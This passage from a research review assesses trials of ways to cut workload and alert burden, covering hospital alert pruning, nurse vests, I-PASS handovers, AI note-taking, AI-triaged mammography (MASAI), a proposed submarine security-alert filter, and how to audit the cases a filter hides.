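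The same problem makes it hard to tell from one accident how much a working arrangement adds to the risk. On the day of the Washington collision, according to Soper, the tower had a separate helicopter controller for less than an hour and a half. If a tower combines the two jobs for nine-tenths of its traffic, about nine-tenths of its accidents would happen while they are combined even if combining them added no risk. The timing of the accident therefore adds little support to the NTSB's finding, which had other grounds, including the radio record and earlier research on workload.

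The agency did collect some information about close encounters that didn't end in disaster. Between January 2018 and February 2025, planes and helicopters on two routes near the airport came within 500 feet of each other 348 times. These encounters show that the danger existed for years before the collision. To find out whether combining the jobs made them more frequent, researchers would need to know who was working which position each time and how much traffic there was, but the tower had no rule requiring anyone to log when it combined the jobs.

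## Trials of ways to reduce the load

It takes a trial to find out whether fewer alerts or lighter workloads prevent harm, and hospitals have run most of these trials. Intensive care doctors gave fewer risky drug combinations when their software warned only about the most dangerous ones. Using AI to sort mammograms reduced radiologists' reading without increasing the number of missed cancers. "Do not interrupt" vests made no clear difference in the largest trial. AI note-taking makes doctors feel less burdened, but researchers have rarely counted the mistakes it leaves in patients' records.

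### Fewer and better alerts

*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition to improve alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, with a golden computer mouse as the trophy. Each volunteer chose an alert, looked up how often colleagues accepted it, reviewed the medical evidence behind it, and proposed keeping it, changing it or switching it off. Some spent two hours on this and others more than 20.

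The hospital's 419 alerts had been appearing 488,425 times a week. Over two three-month rounds in 2020, 24 volunteers reviewed 84 of the alerts. The hospital switched off 10, changed 42 and left 32 alone. To allow for seasonal changes and the pandemic, McCoy and colleagues adjusted the result by the change in how often unmodified alerts appeared. After this adjustment, the programme had removed about 71,000 appearances a week, or 15 per cent. One unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of them.

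*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar concentration in Mayo Clinic hospitals, where 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts caused nearly half of all overrides. A small repair team can therefore make a large difference if it is allowed to change the worst alerts. About half of the interruptions at Mayo came from alerts related to regulations or compliance, which are harder to remove.

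Neither project shows whether patients were better or worse off. Vanderbilt told volunteers to watch related measures of care after each change, but the published results count only alerts and clicks. This gap is common in studies of prescribing alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that 10 of 13 randomised trials and 48 of 56 before-and-after studies did not report patient outcomes.

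*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes how a unit at Mayo included a safety check when it reduced its alarms. The team first watched how staff responded to low-priority oxygen alarms. Of 131 alarms that stopped by themselves, 128 had needed no action, while half of the 48 that staff silenced had needed action. The team therefore tried to reduce the alarms that stopped by themselves. They widened the alarm limits from 90–95 per cent oxygen saturation to 86–97 per cent, doubled the delay before an alarm to 20 seconds, and tried a new sensor.

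Alarms that stopped by themselves fell from 14 to 5 per patient per hour. The babies still spent 50 per cent of their time within the target oxygen range of 90 to 95 per cent. This is reassuring, but they could have spent longer with too little oxygen and less with too much without changing that figure.

The best-designed trial of drug alerts took place in nine Dutch intensive care units. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues switched the units, in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* reports that, among 9,887 patients, the number of such combinations per 1,000 doses fell by 12 per cent after statistical adjustment (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 18). *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* adds that staff monitored more of the remaining combinations properly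 and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial. The other four started using them during the trial, so the 12 per cent combines the effects of removing poor alerts and introducing good ones. Also, the trial's main outcome was a risk of harm rather than actual harm.

In *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) counted falls, a direct measure of harm. Mobilisation alarms sound when a patient who might fall gets out of a bed or chair. Eighteen wards in Melbourne began with their usual alarms, then either reduced or eliminated them, with the date and type of change chosen at random. Managers and clinicians had decided beforehand that the alarms were worth their cost only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000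 patient-days.

Wards that reduced their alarms had an estimated increase of 0.22 falls per 1,000 patient-days, with an upper confidence limit just below 2. Wards told to eliminate alarms had an estimated increase of 0.90, with an upper limit of 3.68, so the researchers couldn't rule out an unacceptable increase. This second result is harder to interpret because the wards were alarm-free in only 29 of 45 monthly records. Patients on these wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less often.

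Together, these studies support removing alerts selectively. Clinicians seem to accept some useless warnings if the danger is great enough. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* quotes one who said that for more serious problems, "having false positives is tolerable".

### Vests that ask people not to interrupt

French health authorities recommended in 2011 that nurses wear a "do not interrupt" vest while preparing and giving medicines. Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, tested the vests in 29 units of four French hospitals. They randomly assigned whole units, because a vest on one nurse could affect how people treated the others. Posters in the vest units also asked patients and relatives to interrupt only in an emergency. Observers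 followed nurses on their rounds, and pharmacists who didn't know which units had vests compared each dose with the prescription.

| | Vest units, before | Vest units, during trial | Other units, before | Other units, during trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doses with an interruption | 13.4% | 15.0% | 23.8% | 20.8% |
| Doses with an error | 4.9% | 7.1% | 6.4% | 6.2% |

The vests had no statistically significant effect on interruptions or errors. During the trial, the interruption rate was 15 per cent in the units with vests and 21 per cent in those without, but the vest units already had fewer interruptions before the vests were introduced.

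Nurses wore the vests for 90 per cent of the observed doses, so a lack of cooperation doesn't explain the result. The source of the interruptions might explain it, since more than half of those in the vest units came from outside the clinical staff. This category included relatives, as well as noise, telephones and missing supplies, which a vest can't prevent.

Vests may work better where colleagues cause most of the interruptions. Berdot and colleagues discuss an earlier randomised trial, led by Johanna Westbrook, in which the interruption rate fell from 56 to 38 per cent with vests and from 59 to 57 per cent without them. That trial covered one hospital and didn't measure medication errors.

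Even a vest that stopped interruptions might not have made these French units safer. The published counts give a nurse error rate during the trial of 6.9 per cent for interrupted doses and 6.5 per cent for uninterrupted ones. Interruptions were much more strongly linked to errors among the Australian emergency doctors writing prescriptions. A nurse who loses their place can reread the written order, while a prescriber may have only a plan in their head to return to. The French trial was also designed to detect a 45 per cent drop in errors, so it could have missed a small benefit.

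The nurses' vests may also discourage patients from speaking up about urgent needs, as surgical patients reported in a study cited by Berdot and colleagues.

### A fixed structure for handovers

I-PASS is a standard order for telling the next doctor about a patient. The outgoing doctor gives the illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, and the situation awareness and contingency plans, which cover what might go wrong and what to do about it. The receiving doctor then gives a synthesis, repeating the main points and asking questions. This lets the outgoing doctor notice when something important hasn't got across. The first-year doctors in Vivian Chang's study usually failed to notice this.

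In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues published a study of the I-PASS handover programme in nine North American children's hospitals, covering 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 events. Doctors still spent about two and a half minutes handing over each patient.

Few studies of remedies have measured harm as directly as the I-PASS study, but it had no comparison group. All nine hospitals adopted I-PASS, and the researchers compared the months before with the months after. If the hospitals also improved their staffing or software in that time, the results would include those benefits. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, at 3.0 events per 100 admissions before and 2.8 after, which makes a general improvement in patients' health a less likely explanation for the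 results.

The programme also included workshops, practice sessions, a written template and feedback from senior doctors who observed handovers, so the study can't separate the effect of the new structure from the effect of these other measures. It also doesn't show that the same headings would make an AI-written summary safe. A doctor who repeats an I-PASS summary aloud is talking to someone who has looked after the patient and may remember what the summary left out.

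### AI note-taking

AI note-taking tools listen to a consultation and draft the record. According to *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026), two randomised trials suggest that these tools ease the load on doctors. In the larger trial, Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors to one of two tools or to their usual method for 12 weeks. Doctors with a tool reported a lower task load, and their exhaustion score improved by 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 4. One of the tools reduced documentation time by 9.5 per cent.

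Afshar and colleagues introduced a tool in stages to 66 primary care clinicians over 24 weeks. A score for exhaustion and disengagement improved by 0.44 points (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62). Participants in both trials knew whether they had the tool, which could have affected how they rated their own tiredness.

Gong and colleagues pooled results from studies of clinical AI and found that the odds of burnout were about half as high with AI note-taking (odds ratio 0.47, confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). But all three studies behind this estimate compared the same clinicians before and after they started using it, without a control group. The prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in new settings, ran from 0.06 to 3.82, so burnout could fall sharply at one hospital and rise at another.

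In two before-and-after studies, clinicians reported less time pressure and effort. The pooled reductions in mental demand and documentation time were not statistically significant. Gong and colleagues rate the evidence as moderately certain for workload and weak for burnout, and note that most participants were volunteers who adopted the tools early.

Other kinds of AI have added work. In one study, radiologists took 23.1 minutes to read a prostate scan with AI and 15.7 minutes without it. In another, the workload score of emergency staff rose from 43 to 57 after their hospital introduced a sepsis prediction tool. An alert or a marked scan gives the doctor something extra to check, whereas drafting a note replaces a task the doctor had to do anyway.

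The main outcomes of both randomised note-taking trials were how clinicians felt, not how many mistakes entered the records. Doctors would probably also feel less burdened if they stopped checking drafts, so a drop in reported burden does not show that they were still checking. None of the 21 studies in the review used a validated instrument to measure the burden of checking AI output or the tendency to trust it too much.

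### AI-sorted mammograms

In MASAI, the Swedish trial in which radiologists found more cancers with AI support, software scored each mammography examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two, the usual number, read those that scored 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the software also advised the radiologists as they read.

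An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, with a false positive rate of 1.5 per cent in both groups. The difference in cancers found was not quite statistically significant, but there was no sign that radiologists missed more cancers with AI.

In the full trial, AI support reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Reading every mammogram only once would have cut readings by 50 per cent, so most women in the AI group must have had a single reader.

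The latest results cover *interval cancers*, which appear between screening rounds and are the best available check on what the radiologists missed. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer of them, enough to show that the method was not unacceptably worse, but not that it was better. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

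MASAI measured both the work saved and the disease missed, which few trials of any remedy have done. It can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans and how much from the software's advice. Radiologists may have found more cancers because the software pointed them out, even if removing the second reader caused them to miss a few. The results so far don't cover deaths from breast cancer.

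The examinations with lower scores still need attention. In a separate group of women, the software version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87 per cent of cancers found at screening but 45 per cent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the examinations for the other 55 per cent of interval cancers. A second reader might not have found all of these, because some may not have been visible at the time.

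### Changing who receives an alert

Sometimes an alert is useful but goes to the wrong person. One Mayo Clinic alert warned bedside nurses when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, just after Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, although nobody had changed the alert's software. Nurses at the worst-affected site thought the infection-control team should handle these mismatches. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert only to that team, but didn't measure the effect.

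In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose a more ambitious system that would change what a person receives from moment to moment. It is meant for a submarine's fire control technician, who tracks nearby vessels and plans the use of weapons. In the proposal, the technician also watches a security display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. An AI investigates suspicious activity and writes out its reasoning for the technician to check.

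Unlike air traffic managers, a submarine's crew can't limit the traffic around them, so the proposed software would reduce the sailor's security work instead:

1. It estimates the crew's load from data that the submarine already records. A torpedo in the water, travel near the surface, more than 15 nearby vessels, or at least three manoeuvres in an hour would each count as high load. Travelling deep would count as low.
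2. It converts that load into a budget for how much the sailor can review. A higher load means a smaller budget.
3. It separately estimates how exposed the network is to attack. Exposure rises when the submarine communicates with the outside world.
4. It estimates the risk of each alert, partly from the AI's confidence and the length of its reasoning. Long reasoning also takes more of the budget to review.
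5. It chooses what to do with the alert. It can log the alert without showing it, show the sailor only the riskiest step in the reasoning, ask for a check of the whole argument, or send the case to specialists on shore. The last option needs a working connection.
6. It spends the budget on the most valuable reviews first. As the load rises, a low-value alert has to meet a higher standard to reach the sailor. As exposure rises, the standard falls.

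During a routine communications session, for example, load is low and exposure is high, so the sailor would see more alerts. When the submarine is evading a torpedo and has no outside connection, the software would hold back nearly all low-value alerts.

Nobody has tested the system. Its central idea is that the submarine's data can predict how well a person reviews alerts, which Conklin and colleagues call a hypothesis. The thresholds are starting points that they would still have to calibrate. A test could replay recorded voyages with planted intrusions and compare this method with one based only on each alert's risk.

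The main concern raised in the proposal is complacency. If the software handles more alerts whenever the sailor is busy, the sailor may get used to approving the rest without checking them, and people are especially prone to this when they have several tasks. The proposal therefore includes occasional compulsory reviews of cases the software would otherwise handle alone, and every hidden alert is kept for a later audit.

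Another danger is that the software would hide the most alerts when missing one could be most harmful. The crew of a submarine in a crowded, shallow passage is busy, and an intrusion there could do great damage. Conklin and colleagues answer that a high load affects only low-value alerts. But the software rates the alerts, so if it wrongly rated an intrusion alert as low-value, the sailor would be less likely to see it at such a time.

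An attacker might try to create the load. Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals for this reason, such as how quickly the display changes, but they list the volume of alerts among the data for estimating the sailor's capacity. An intruder who could set off hundreds of harmless alerts might make the sailor appear too busy to see the serious one.

### Checking what a filter removes

A filter saves work by keeping cases away from people, and some of those cases will contain errors. This is true of a switched-off drug alert, a mammogram with one reader, and a security alert that AI closes. Organisations can only find out what they are missing by examining some of the cases the filter removed.

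As with closed security alerts, random checks must cover many cases when errors are rare. If a share p of the hidden cases are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n. An auditor who checks 300 cases and finds no errors can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 in 100. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000, the auditor would need about 3,000 cases without an error. At four minutes each, that would take 200 hours, which could use up much of the time the filter saved.

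Auditors can find more errors by concentrating on doubtful cases. Suppose a filter hides 10,000 cases, and it is wrong about 2 per cent of the 1,000 closest to its cut-off and 0.1 per cent of the other 9,000. A random sample of 500 hidden cases would contain between one and two errors on average, while a sample of 400 from near the cut-off and 100 from the rest would contain about eight.

The sample should still include some cases that the filter marked as safe. In this example, such cases contain 9 of the 29 errors, and an auditor who looked only near the cut-off would miss them. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor must also weight each group by its actual size, because the sample deliberately over-represents doubtful cases.

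An audit works best when the auditor has evidence that the filter didn't use. The MASAI trial had such evidence because a missed cancer eventually causes symptoms or appears at the next screening, and someone can then trace it back to the original score. A hospital that retires a drug alert could similarly follow patients who received the combination the alert used to warn about.

One audit at the start isn't enough, because the cases or the workplace can change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on past images from five British screening services. The system then had a trial run at 12 sites, where it did not affect patients' care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to recalibrate the system's threshold. If the system had already been deciding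 which mammograms got a second reader, the old threshold could have left too many or too few mammograms with a single reader.
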